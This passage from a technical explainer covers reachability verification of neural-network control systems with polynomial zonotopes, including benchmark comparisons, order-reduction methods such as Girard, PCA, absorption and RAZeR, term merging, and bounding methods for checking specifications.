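The choice matters mainly for plants with fractions in their equations, such as some vehicle and orbital models, and for controllers that blend several modes with sigmoids. For plants with polynomial equations, the two versions return identical sets, which Xie and Alanwar confirmed in 280 pairs of runs. For sines, cosines and exponentials, they show that Chebyshev polynomials allow sets at most about twice as wide for the same error, so the pendulum would gain little.

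Their guarantees are also for a different model, a fixed formula that computes the next state from the current one, such as one step of a numerical integration method. Extending them to continuous motion requires another error set in every step and an enclosure of the states between steps. Conservative polynomialization already includes both.

### Comparisons on plants without a network

Kochdumper and Althoff tested sparse polynomial zonotopes on four plants without neural networks. In the table, "quadratic zonotopes" are the older form of polynomial zonotopes, which has a maximum degree of two.

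| Plant | States | Initial set | Zonotopes | Quadratic zonotopes | Sparse polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | $[1.23,1.57]\times[2.34,2.46]$ | 9.33 s, no proof | 13.38 s, no proof | 16.52 s, proof |
| Drivetrain | 11 | half as wide as in the 2019 competition | 221 s, with splitting | 93 s, with splitting | 15 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | as in the 2019 competition | 11.8 s | not tested | 10.1 s |
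| Gene network | 12 to 48 | as in an earlier study | not tested | not tested | 6 to 122 s |

The Van der Pol oscillator follows the equations $\dot{x}_1 = x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2 = (1-x_1^2)x_2 - x_1$, whose solutions settle into a repeating cycle. The task was to prove that this cycle is stable. Without splitting, only sparse polynomial zonotopes gave sets tight enough to prove this, although they took almost twice as long as zonotopes. All three formats used a time step of 0.005 seconds and a maximum of 50 generators per dimension.

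In his 2013 experiment, Althoff computed a full cycle with quadratic zonotopes, starting from $[1.25,1.55]\times[2.28,2.32]$, while the set computed with ordinary zonotopes grew without limit. Quadratic zonotopes were not enough in the later experiment, where the initial set has 3.4 times the area. The two experiments also start in slightly different places, so set size may not be the only reason.

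On the drivetrain, all three formats could be used to prove that the engine torque stays at or above 59 newton metres after 1.5 seconds. The two older formats took longer because they needed splitting. The drivetrain's equations are linear in each mode. The nonlinearity comes from Kochdumper and Althoff's technique for handling switches between modes, so this result provides less evidence about nonlinear plants than the first one.

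The spacecraft result is weak evidence for the format. The difference of 1.7 seconds is small, and Kochdumper and Althoff took the zonotope time from CORA's entry in the 2019 competition, which may have run on a different computer. They also used a separate new method to compute where the set crosses from one mode to another. The gene network example has no comparison, but it shows that the computation remains feasible with 48 state variables.

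A 2013 experiment by Althoff separates the effect of the Taylor expansion from that of the set format. He used a strongly nonlinear model of ageing in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy. The model has nine state variables, and his initial set was 20 times as wide in each as the one in an earlier study.

| Method | Sets at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Linearization with zonotopes | 98 | 18,316 s |
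| Polynomialization with zonotopes | 6 | 4,121 s |
| Polynomialization with quadratic zonotopes | 1 | 1,180 s |

Keeping the quadratic terms of the plant made the computation 4.4 times as fast, even though zonotopes had to enclose the curved sets. Switching from zonotopes to polynomial zonotopes made it another 3.5 times as fast. Most of the remaining time, 1,121 seconds, went into bounding the Lagrange remainder, which depends little on the set format.

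The three methods gave similar accuracy in this experiment, because splitting compensates for a coarser approximation. The main benefit of polynomial zonotopes was avoiding splitting. One state variable caused most of the error, so the other methods mostly had to split in a single direction. The number of sets would grow exponentially with the number of such variables.

### How long the link to the initial state lasts

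The factors for the initial set can persist over many cycles. For the pendulum, $\alpha_1$ stands for the initial angle and $\alpha_2$ for the initial angular velocity. The network step, the join, the plant step and the projection all preserve these two factors, so a set several cycles later still contains terms such as $\alpha_1^2\alpha_2$. Fixing $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ in that set gives an enclosure of the states the pendulum can reach from one particular starting state.

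*Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2019) shows how to avoid repeating the reachability analysis when the user narrows the initial set. The software narrows the ranges of the factors and evaluates the stored polynomials. The result still contains every state reachable from the smaller initial set. One application is searching for an initial state that violates the specification.

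The enclosure for a single starting state becomes less precise with time. In the hand-worked cycle above, $a = 1$ gives the interval $[0, 0.25]$ after one cycle, where the true state is 0, and $[-0.28, 0.18]$ after two. The width grows from 0.25 to 0.46 because the second pass through the network adds a new error and loses part of the relation between the old error and $a$. With ordinary zonotopes, the widths are 0.5 after one cycle and 0.67 after two.

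Several steps of the procedure weaken the link in this way:

- Approximation errors from the network and the set $\mathcal{R}^\Delta$ from the plant become independent generators. They may depend on the initial state in reality, but the set no longer records how.
- Quadratic maps and exact additions lose relations that involve independent factors. This affects the plant step because the same error appears in its linear and quadratic terms.
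- Order reduction encloses small generators in a zonotope. If these include dependent generators, the software gives up their relation to the initial state.

Disturbances also enter as independent generators, but this loses nothing, because they have no relation to the initial state in the first place.

As the independent part grows, later quadratic maps become less accurate. Kochdumper and Althoff counter this with an operation called "restructure", which encloses all independent generators in a box or a similar simple shape with one generator per dimension, and gives each of the new generators a new dependent factor. The algorithm does this when the independent part has become too large relative to the dependent part. If the set would then have too many dependent factors, the software removes old ones, which also loses their relation to the initial state.

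The new factors describe uncertainty in the state at the time of the operation. They have new identifiers, so they don't restore any link to the initial state. In later cycles, they can still relate the current state to the network's command, which is enough for the two to cancel. Finding the states reached from a particular initial state depends on the remaining original factors.

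## How order reduction keeps the set small enough to compute

Every pass through the network and the plant adds generators to the set, and without a limit the computation would run out of memory within a few layers. Order reduction prevents this by replacing many generators with a few, so that the new set still contains the old one. The order of a set is its number of generators divided by its dimension, so four generators in two dimensions give an order of 2.

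### How fast the set grows

A layer of quadratic neurons keeps each of the $h$ dependent generators in scaled form and adds the square of each and the product of each pair:

$$h \;\to\; h + \tfrac12 h(h+1).$$

Two generators become 5 after one layer, 20 after two and 230 after three. Merging terms with equal exponents slows this growth. With two dependent factors, the merged set has at most 5 non-constant terms up to degree 2, 14 up to degree 4 and 44 up to degree 8. Merging helps less when there are more factors. With ten inputs, the limits are 65, 1,000 and 43,757.

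The $q$ independent generators grow even faster. In the formula of Kochdumper and colleagues for the image under a quadratic function, each of them is multiplied by every dependent generator and by every independent one, including itself. Each product receives its own factor. The layer then adds one error generator for each of its $v$ neurons:

$$q \;\to\; q + hq + \tfrac12 q(q+1) + v.$$

The table shows the result for a network with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer.

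| Layers passed | Dependent, without merging | Dependent, merged | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 350 |
| 3 | 230 | 44 | 66,695 |

A fourth layer would bring the number of independent generators to more than 2.2 billion. These figures assume that every neuron needs an approximation. This is always true for sigmoid and tanh, but a ReLU neuron whose input cannot change sign adds no error.

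With linear approximations, which create no products, the same network would have only 2 dependent and 60 independent generators after three layers. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore suggest linear approximations as an alternative to order reduction.

The exponents also grow, because each quadratic layer and each second-order time step of the plant can double the highest degree. With two such layers and one time step per control cycle, the degree could reach 32,768 after five cycles. Kochdumper and Althoff observe that generators with large exponents are usually short, so order reduction tends to remove them. They do not limit the exponents directly.

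### The reduction algorithm

Kochdumper and Althoff reduce a polynomial zonotope in $n$ dimensions to a chosen order $\rho_d$ as follows:

1. Count the generators to remove. Their replacement will need $n$ generators, so at most $n(\rho_d - 1)$ of the old ones can stay. The number to remove is $a = \lceil h + q - n(\rho_d - 1) \rceil$, or all of them if $a$ is larger than $h+q$.
2. Sort all generators, dependent and independent together, by Euclidean length, and select the $a$ shortest.
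3. Enclose the selected part in an ordinary zonotope by giving each multiplier its own new factor.
4. Reduce this zonotope to $n$ generators, for example by enclosing it in a box.
5. Add the centre of the result to the offset, and append its generators to the independent ones. The remaining old generators keep their exponents.

Finally, the software deletes any row of the exponent matrix that now contains only zeros, because no generator uses that factor any more.

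(Kochdumper and Althoff add 1 to the count in step 1 because they store the offset as a generator. Taken literally, the formula also shrinks sets that are already within the limit. For example, a two-dimensional set with four generators and a target order of 2 would still lose two of them to a box. A program should therefore check the order first.)

#### Why the new set contains the old one

The new set contains every point $x$ of the old set. For the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that produce $x$, we can write $x = k + r$, where $k$ contains the offset and the generators that stay, and $r$ contains the selected ones. The zonotope from step 3 contains $r$ because it allows every value that the multipliers can take. The smaller description from step 4 encloses that zonotope, so some choice of its new factors also gives $r$. Combining these factors with the old values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$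 in $k$ gives $x$ as a point of the new set.

The new set can be larger because step 4 may add points to the zonotope and because the new factors can vary independently of the $\alpha$ that remain in $k$.

The proof never changes the values of the surviving factors, so the enclosure also holds for each initial state separately. If we fix the factors of one initial state, the reduced set still contains every point that the original set allowed for it, although usually with more uncertainty.

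### A reduction worked by hand

The two-dimensional set from the definition has three dependent generators and one independent generator, so its order is 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_1 + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_2 + \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_1^3\alpha_2 + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\beta_1.$$

A target order of 1.5 allows three generators. The replacement needs two of them, so only one old generator can stay. The old generators, in the order listed above, have lengths 2, 2.24, 2.83 and 1, so the algorithm keeps the longest, $(2,2)\,\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$, and replaces the other three.

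None of the selected generators has only even exponents, so the offset doesn't move. Adding the absolute values of their entries gives a box that extends $2+1+1 = 4$ to either side in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The reduced set is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_1^3\alpha_2 + \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\beta_1 + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\beta_2.$$

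The interval bounds that the software computes from the enclosing zonotope are $[-2,10]\times[0,8]$ both before and after the reduction. They stay the same because the software computes them by adding up the absolute values in each row, and a box preserves these sums.

The set itself has grown in area from about 32 to 80, and it now contains the point $(1,2)$, which lay in the dent of the old set. The true range of $x_1$ used to be $[0,10]$, so the lower bound of $-2$ was loose, but the new set does extend to $-2$. The new set is also convex, because the multiplier $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$ appears only once and no longer varies together with any other term, so it behaves like an independent factor.

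The loss widens the bounds after the next matrix multiplication. In the old set, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ is $2\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 + \beta_1$, which lies in $[-4,4]$. In the reduced set, it is $4\beta_1 - 2\beta_2$, which lies in $[-6,6]$. The reduction also weakens the link to the initial state. For $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the old set limited $x_1$ to $[5,7]$ and fixed $x_2$ at 4, but the reduced set allows the whole box $[0,8]\times[2,6]$.

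An order of 1.5 is much lower than usual, but the same effect occurs at higher orders, where the generators in the box are shorter. Comparing interval bounds immediately before and after a reduction cannot show how much harm it does.

### Choosing which generators to remove

Ranking by Euclidean length is simple, but it ignores direction. A generator that is parallel to an axis fits into a box without any loss, however long it is. Antoine Girard's reduction method of 2005 therefore ranks the generators of ordinary zonotopes by

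$$\|g\|_1 - \|g\|_\infty,$$

the sum of the entries' absolute values minus the largest of them. The generator $(10,0)$ scores 0, so Girard's rule would box it before $(1,1)$, which scores 1. The method of Christophe Combastel boxes the shortest generators, as Kochdumper and Althoff do.

A generator's length also depends on the units. If a model measures positions in metres and speeds in kilometres per second, the generators that mainly describe speed look short, so order reduction removes them first, even if the controller relies on speed.

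For polynomial zonotopes, the ranking has another weakness because it doesn't account for the exponents. In the example, it kept the mixed term $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$ but removed the two linear terms that made it worth keeping. The algorithm also ranks a generator with only even exponents by its full length, although such a generator adds only half its length to each side of the enclosing zonotope.

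### Enclosing the removed part

The choice in step 4 comes from research on ordinary zonotopes. As *Ellipsotopes* (2021) notes, most methods box some of the generators, and polynomial zonotopes can use the same strategy. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, describe three main options:

- Boxing encloses the generators in a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. Girard's and Combastel's methods do this.
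- The method based on principal component analysis, or PCA, first finds the directions in which the generators are longest overall and aligns the box with them. It comes from a 2017 comparison by Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff.
- Absorption, the method of Scott and colleagues, chooses $n$ generators $G^*$ as a basis and stretches them until they cover the others. It expresses each other generator $g$ as $G^* v$ and lengthens the $i$-th basis generator by the factor $1 + |v_i|$, with the $|v_i|$ added up if there are several.

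They give quite different results when applied to the three generators that the worked example removes. The range in the last column also includes the generator it keeps, which cancels in the difference.

| Method | New generators | Area of the enclosure | Range of $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24 | $[-4, 4]$ |
| Box | $(4,0)$, $(0,2)$ | 32 | $[-6, 6]$ |
| PCA | $(3.79, 2.34)$, $(-1.45, 2.34)$ | 49 | $[-5.2, 5.2]$ |
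| Absorption | $(3,0)$, $(1,2)$ | 24 | $[-4, 4]$ |

Absorption loses nothing here because $(1,0)$ is parallel to $(2,0)$ and lengthens it. The PCA box has the largest area but bounds the difference more tightly than the upright box, so area alone doesn't determine which enclosure suits the next step.

#### Why absorption often fails

The good result for absorption depends on the basis. Suppose the basis consists of $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, which are almost parallel, and the generator to absorb is $(0,1)$. Since $(0,1) = -10\,(1,0) + 10\,(1,0.1)$, both basis generators become 11 times as long. The set's horizontal extent grows from 2 units on either side to 22, although the absorbed generator has no horizontal component.

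Krsmanović and colleagues tested the methods on eleven scenarios with nonlinear plants, each at four maximum orders (3, 5, 10 and 20), for a total of 44 runs. All runs used ordinary zonotopes, and none included a neural network.

| Method | Completed runs |
|---|---|
| Girard | 43 |
| Combastel | 39 |
| PCA | 18 |
| Scott | 9 |
| RAZeR | 44 |

In the other runs, the set grew uncontrollably. Girard's method was the most reliable of the four established ones, followed by Combastel's, but it did not always give the tightest set. On the jet engine scenario at order 3, Girard's and Combastel's methods failed, while absorption gave a final set size of 0.0276 and PCA gave 0.105.

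#### Looking ahead to the next step

RAZeR combines boxing and absorption. Its developers argue that reduction should prepare the set for the matrix $M$ that will be applied next. To estimate the harm from boxing a generator $g$, they compare the bounds after the next step with and without the box:

$$\big\|\,|M|\,|g|\,\big\|_1 - \|Mg\|_1.$$

For the difference $x_1 - x_2$, the matrix is $M = (1\ \ {-1})$. Replacing the generator $(1,2)$ with a box widens the bounds by $3 - 1 = 2$ units on either side, as in the worked example. Replacing $(2,0)$ and $(1,0)$ adds no width.

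A similar formula estimates how much absorption enlarges the set, with $MG^*$ in place of $M$ and $v$ in place of $g$ in its first term. The algorithm absorbs each generator for which absorption has the smaller estimate, then applies Girard's method to the rest. Both operations enclose the original set, so a poor estimate can make the result looser but cannot make the verification unsound.

RAZeR was at least as tight as the best of the four older methods in 82% of cases, and its average running time was 10% longer than the best competitor's. It did worse on the jet engine, where its value at order 3 was 0.159, and on Robertson's chemical reaction model. Krsmanović and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate predictions of the next matrix.

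They also tested a version for when the next matrix is unknown. It estimates the penalty for boxing a generator as a fixed fraction $\tau$ of the generator's size. With $\tau = 0.1$, this version also completed all 44 runs, and in some of them it was much tighter than the version that uses the real next matrix. On the Laub-Loomis model of enzyme activity, with the wider initial set and order 3, its final value was 0.32, compared with 1.35 for the version with the real matrix and 1.69 for Girard's method. With $\tau = 10$, the preference for absorption was too strong, and only 24 runs finished.

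A slower alternative, also from 2026, tries several reduction methods over the coming steps and picks the best. Krsmanović and colleagues adapted it to their benchmarks and found that RAZeR often matched or beat it. RAZeR was also five times as fast as the alternative's fastest variant and 100 times as fast as one that looks five steps ahead.

RAZeR does not transfer directly to polynomial zonotopes. Step 4 of the reduction algorithm leaves room for only $n$ generators, which is not enough for both a stretched basis and a box. Unless RAZeR chooses absorption for every generator, it would have to box the stretched basis as well, and the resulting box would be at least as large as the one from Girard's method. Keeping both would require more room for the removed part, such as $2n$ generators. The estimates RAZeR uses to choose also assume that the next step is linear and do not account for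 quadratic maps.

Reduction can also be treated as an optimisation problem. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) searches for a zonotope with fewer generators that minimises an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far any point of one set can be from the other set. Its example starts with 12 generators in two dimensions and reduces their number by a factor of three. The search takes many iterations, which is a drawback for a control loop, where the set is reduced after every time step.

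### How low to set the order, and when to reduce

Kochdumper and Althoff recommend a default maximum order of 50 and use Girard's method in step 4. Since that step reduces the selected part to order 1, it encloses all the selected generators in a box without using Girard's ranking rule. They used an order of 50 for the Van der Pol oscillator, but only 10 for the spacecraft and the gene network.

The benefit of a higher order depends on the plant. Krsmanović and colleagues raised the order from 3 to 20 on the wider Laub-Loomis set, which reduced the final value for Girard's method from 1.69 to 0.0605, a factor of 28, and increased the time only from 38 to 43 seconds. On a genetic model, the same change reduced the value only from 0.111 to 0.107.

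Higher orders take more computation with polynomial zonotopes, because a quadratic map multiplies the generators with each other. For a plant with 12 states, an order of 10 allows 120 generators, and a quadratic map turns them into 7,380 generators before any are merged. An order of 50 allows 600 generators, which the same map turns into 180,900.

Kochdumper and colleagues advise reducing the set after each layer of the network and merging terms with equal exponents. Merging should come first, because terms can no longer cancel once reduction has enclosed them in separate boxes.

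Reducing the set after one layer also limits the work in the next. In the network with 20 neurons per layer, the set has 364 generators after two layers. Without a reduction, the quadratic map in the third layer would produce 66,794 generators before merging. If the software first reduces the set to order 5, or 100 generators, the map produces 5,150. Reducing the set only after the third layer would give the same final order, but the software would have to build the large set first.

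The same order allows a different number of generators as the dimension changes. An order of 50 allows 100 generators for a plant with two states and 1,000 in a layer of 20 neurons. In the layer, the replacement box has 20 generators, one for each neuron. The boxed part loses all the relations between neurons that would let terms cancel in the next layer.

Reducing the set inside the network also complicates the join of states and control inputs. The formula for that join relies on the control inputs having the same leading columns as the states, but a reduction can remove or replace some of those columns. The software then has to match the remaining dependent columns by their exponents. Independent generators are harder to match, because two columns in the same position may now describe different errors. Treating their factors as one could exclude states that the system can reach. Giving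 them separate factors is safe, but it loses any relation between them.

### Turning independent generators back into dependent ones

Every reduction moves part of the set into the independent generators. These are cheap to store, but quadratic maps treat them poorly. Suppose the state is $x = 0.5 + 0.5\,\beta$, which lies between 0 and 1, and a plant step adds the linear part $x$ to the quadratic part $-x^2$. The true result lies in $[0, 0.25]$. The quadratic map stores the square as $0.375 + 0.5\,\beta_1 + 0.125\,\beta_2$, with new factors that have no relation to $\beta$, so the sum becomes

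$$0.125 + 0.5\,\beta - 0.5\,\beta_1 - 0.125\,\beta_2,$$

which ranges from $-1$ to $1.25$. If $\beta$ is first turned into a dependent factor $\alpha$, the linear terms cancel and the result is $0.25 - 0.25\,\alpha^2$, which is exact.

The "restructure" operation first reduces the independent part to $n$ generators, then makes this change for the whole part. For the reduction, Kochdumper and Althoff combine PCA with Girard's method.

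They trigger the operation when the ratio of two volumes exceeds a threshold $\mu_d$:

$$\frac{\text{volume of the box around the independent part}}{\text{volume of the box around the dependent part}} > \mu_d.$$

In the worked example, the independent part is initially just $(1,0)$. Its box has no height, so the ratio is 0. After the reduction, the boxes have areas of 32 and 16, so the ratio is 2. Restructuring would then turn $(4,0)$ and $(0,2)$ into dependent generators without further loss, since they already form a box. A weakness of the test is that an independent part that is flat in one direction has a ratio of 0 and never triggers restructuring, even if it is very long.

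Restructuring is worthwhile when the independent part is large and later steps are strongly nonlinear, because the lost products are then large too. It helps little when the plant and the network are nearly linear over the set. Its drawbacks are that reducing many independent generators to $n$ usually enlarges the set, and that each new factor adds a row to the exponent matrix.

Kochdumper and Althoff report that $\mu_d$ can affect their algorithm's performance more than any other parameter except the time step. Lowering this threshold can make the result more accurate, but a very low value makes it less accurate because many operations then each enlarge the set. They set $\mu_d$ to 0.01 for the Van der Pol oscillator, with up to 100 dependent factors. For the spacecraft and the gene network, they set it to 1, with up to 10 and 50 factors respectively. Their default limit is 50 factors, and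 they leave choosing these values automatically to future research.

### Merging terms with similar exponents

Order reduction does the most damage when it separates dependent terms that largely cancel. High-degree polynomials produce many such terms. Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes*, address this by merging similar terms before the reduction. One of their examples is the set

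$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_1\alpha_2^4 + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_1\alpha_2^2.$$

The two terms nearly cancel in the first coordinate, but the enclosing zonotope gives them separate factors and returns $[0,4]$ for it. On $[-1,1]$, however, $\alpha_2^4$ and $\alpha_2^2$ never differ by more than 0.25. The method therefore replaces $\alpha_2^4$ with $\alpha_2^2$ and covers the difference with an independent generator that is a quarter as long as the original one:

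$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_1\alpha_2^2 + \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\beta.$$

The first coordinate now lies in $[1.75, 2.25]$, which is its true range. The bounds for the second coordinate widen from $[-3,7]$ to $[-3.5,7.5]$, but the area of the enclosing zonotope falls from 20 to 5.

Relaxation replaces one dependent generator with an independent one, so the number of generators stays the same. It therefore prepares the set for order reduction but isn't a substitute for it. The new generator is usually short, so enclosing it in a box adds little over-approximation error, and the merged term keeps its dependence on $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$.

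(The published formula has a sign error for terms whose exponents are all even. Since $\alpha^4$ is never larger than $\alpha^2$, replacing $\alpha^4$ with $\alpha^2$ means that the correction must point downwards, but the formula shifts the offset upwards. For the curve of points $(\alpha^4, \alpha^2)$, the resulting set would not contain $(0.25, 0.5)$, which is on the curve.)

#### Choosing which terms to merge

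A set with many generators has many pairs that could be merged. Ladner and Althoff treat each dependent generator as a node in a graph and connect two nodes if their exponents differ in only one factor. These two exponents must both be even or both be odd, unless the lower one is zero. The weight of each connection is the largest difference between the two powers of that factor on $[-1,1]$. A greedy algorithm then keeps only the lowest-weight connection from each node to a lower exponent and merges generators along these connections.

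A chosen threshold $\eta$ prevents terms from merging into exponents below it. With $\eta = 10$, only high powers merge and the set hardly changes, while with $\eta = 1$ far more terms merge, which makes the set simpler but somewhat larger. The running time is polynomial in the size of the set's representation.

#### Experiments

In the first experiment, Ladner and Althoff verified the classification of one image of a handwritten digit by a ReLU network with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. They increased the permitted change per pixel from 0.05 to 0.075, where ordinary zonotopes failed. To save time, they replaced the network with a smaller one that had proven error bounds.

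| Method | Splits the output set | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | no | 0.05 s | unknown |
| Polynomial zonotopes | no | 0.16 s | unknown |
| Polynomial zonotopes | yes | 23.22 s | verified |
| Polynomial zonotopes with relaxation | no | 0.27 s | verified |

Relaxation was 86 times as fast as splitting. The unrelaxed polynomial zonotope was already good enough to prove the property, but the software could not bound it tightly without splitting it. These results come from only one image, however, and that image suits the method well because zonotopes fail on it while polynomial zonotopes succeed.

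The second experiment compared order reduction with and without prior relaxation on random sigmoid and ReLU networks in the same six sizes, with 50 repetitions for each of the twelve combinations. Relaxation gave tighter results on average for every combination. In random directions, the bounds were between 8% and 58% smaller. The enclosing box shrank much more by volume, in one case to 0.0004 of its volume without relaxation. Because that case has ten output dimensions, this corresponds to sides a little under half as long.

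Ladner and Althoff also compared relaxation with recursive splitting. Splitting was usually tighter. For the largest ReLU networks, its box had about 1/800 of the volume of relaxation's box, which corresponds to sides about half as long. For the largest sigmoid networks, relaxation was tighter by every measure and needed only one set.

In all these tests, the network runs only once. Ladner and Althoff expect relaxation to help with dynamical systems too, but did not test it on them. In a control loop, each replacement would add a small independent generator in every cycle, and later quadratic maps would multiply these errors. But the exponents also grow from cycle to cycle, so there would be many similar terms to merge.

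## Deciding whether the specification holds

After each step, CORA has to compare the computed set with the goal or the unsafe region. It is easy to generate points in a polynomial zonotope but hard to determine how far the set extends. If the comparison uses a loose bound, the accuracy gained in analyzing the network and the plant is lost.

The hand-worked control cycle for the controller $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ ended with the set

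$$0.5a - 0.25a^2 - 0.125 + 0.125b.$$

Suppose the specification requires the state to be at most 0.3 after this cycle. The set ranges from -1 to 0.25, so it meets the requirement. However, the software does not have this exact range, so it has to compute bounds on it.

### The interval bound

The cheapest method is the interval bound that the network step computes for every neuron's input, using the enclosing zonotope.

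In the example, the midpoint is $-0.125 - 0.125 = -0.25$, and the interval extends $0.125 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.75$ to either side. The result is $[-1, 0.5]$, no better than for an ordinary zonotope, so the check fails.

Speed matters more when computing bounds inside the network than when checking the specification. The pendulum controller tested by Kochdumper and colleagues has two hidden layers of 25 neurons, so twenty control cycles require 1,000 pairs of lower and upper bounds. Checking that the angle stays between 0 and 1 during the last ten cycles requires only ten pairs, if each cycle is one time step. The software can therefore use a slower method that gives tighter bounds for the final check.

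### From a specification to bounds

Most specifications consist of linear inequalities $h_i^T x \le r_i$. A set satisfies them exactly when the maximum of $h_i^T x$ over the set is at most $r_i$ for every $i$. This maximum, as a function of the direction $h_i$, is called the set's support function.

The set avoids an unsafe region if all its points violate the same inequality defining the region. For example, the unsafe region in the competition's attitude control benchmark is a box in six variables. At each time, a proof only needs one variable whose range in the set does not overlap its range in the box, and this variable can change over time.

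The software should project the set onto the direction $h$ before bounding it, so that terms can cancel, as they did for the difference $x_1 - x_2$ in the two-dimensional example.

Not every specification fits this scheme. In the spacecraft docking benchmark, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft:

$$\sqrt{\dot{s}_x^2 + \dot{s}_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 2n\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}, \qquad n = 0.001027.$$

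No tool has solved the benchmark, which Sasaki and colleagues blame on this nonlinear condition. At the closest permitted starting position, the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, which also leaves very little room for error. A better test would not have been enough for CORA, because the reachable set itself exploded in size.

A goal region can also be curved. Gheorghe and Stoican give sufficient conditions for one constrained polynomial zonotope to lie inside another, and rewrite them without absolute values so that the test runs quickly. The conditions are not necessary, so a failed test does not rule out containment.

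For unsafe regions, another option is to compute the intersection with the reachable set and check whether it is empty. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) gives exact formulas for the intersection, using a set representation that also allows factors that can only be -1 or 1. As with constrained polynomial zonotopes, the formulas alone do not show whether the intersection is empty.

### Splitting a factor or splitting the initial set

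The interval bound becomes tighter if the software divides the range of a factor. To split $a$ at 0, it substitutes $a = \tfrac12(1+a')$ for the upper half and $a = -\tfrac12(1+a')$ for the lower half, where $a'$ again runs from -1 to 1. In the example, the upper half is

$$0.0625 + 0.125a' - 0.0625a'^2 + 0.125b,$$

with an upper bound of 0.3125. The upper bound for the lower half is 0.0625. Splitting the upper half once more reduces the overall bound to 0.266, which proves the limit of 0.3. The excess over the true maximum of 0.25 falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 and then to 0.0156, so each split divides it by four.

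No number of such splits can bring the bound below 0.25, because splitting only tightens the bound on the existing set. That set includes the approximation error $0.125b$, which the network step added for initial states between -1 and 1.

Splitting the initial set removes the error. If the software analyses $[-1,0]$ and $[0,1]$ separately, the ReLU neuron's input cannot change sign in either run, so neither run needs an approximation. Together, the two runs give the exact set $[-1,0]$.

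The factor $a$ represents the initial state, so splitting the factor and splitting the initial set divide the initial states into the same halves. Splitting the factor only rewrites a stored polynomial, and the unsplit set can still go on to the next cycle. The rewriting adds terms, because a power $a^k$ expands into $k+1$ of them. Splitting the initial set requires a new pass through the network and the plant for every part and every later cycle. Dividing each of six state variables into three ranges would take $3^6 = 729$ separate runs.

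It therefore matters which variables are split. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* compares the size of each initial factor's generators in the final set with their size in the initial set. A large ratio means the factor strongly influences the result. The method also measures the size of the part of the set that comes from error factors, which indicates how accurate the enclosure is.

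### Tighter bounds without splitting

Kochdumper and Althoff compute the support function in two parts. The independent generators contribute the sum of their absolute values, which is exact. The dependent part is a polynomial over a box, and any method for bounding such polynomials will work. They name interval arithmetic, Bernstein polynomials and verified global optimisation, which searches the box systematically for the extreme values.

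Bernstein polynomials are the easiest of these to follow by hand after interval arithmetic. For a single factor, we substitute $a = 2t - 1$, so that $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and write the polynomial as

$$\sum_{l=0}^{m} b_l \binom{m}{l} t^l (1-t)^{m-l}.$$

The functions that multiply the coefficients $b_l$ are never negative and add up to 1. Each value of the polynomial is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest coefficient. *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2025) uses this property to bound polynomials that certify the safety of systems with random disturbances.

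In the example, the part without $b$ becomes $-0.875 + 2t - t^2$. Its Bernstein coefficients are -0.875, 0.125 and 0.125, so it lies in $[-0.875, 0.125]$. Widening this interval by 0.125 on each side to account for $b$ gives the exact range, $[-1, 0.25]$, without splitting.

Bernstein bounds can be looser than the interval bound. For $a^2$, the Bernstein coefficients are 1, -1 and 1, which gives $[-1,1]$, while the interval rule for even exponents gives $[0,1]$. Both intervals contain the true range, so a program can compute both and keep their intersection.

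The next table also includes a case with two factors. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes*, ask whether the two-dimensional example set touches the region where $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. Projected onto this direction, the set is

$$8 + \beta_1 + 2\alpha_1 + 3\alpha_2 + 4\alpha_1^3\alpha_2.$$

Its minimum is 2, so the set does not touch the region. A proof requires a lower bound above 0.

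| Method | Upper bound, one-dimensional set | Lower bound of $x_1 + x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 | 2 |
| Interval bound | 0.5 | -2 |
| Interval bound with splitting | 0.266 (3 pieces) | 1 (3 pieces) |
| Bernstein | 0.25 | -0.67 |
| Bernstein with one split | 0.25 | 2 |

For $x_1 + x_2$, three pieces are enough if the software splits $\alpha_2$ first and then splits $\alpha_1$ in the lower half. If it starts with $\alpha_1$, the interval bounds for the two halves are 0 and -1, and it needs four pieces.

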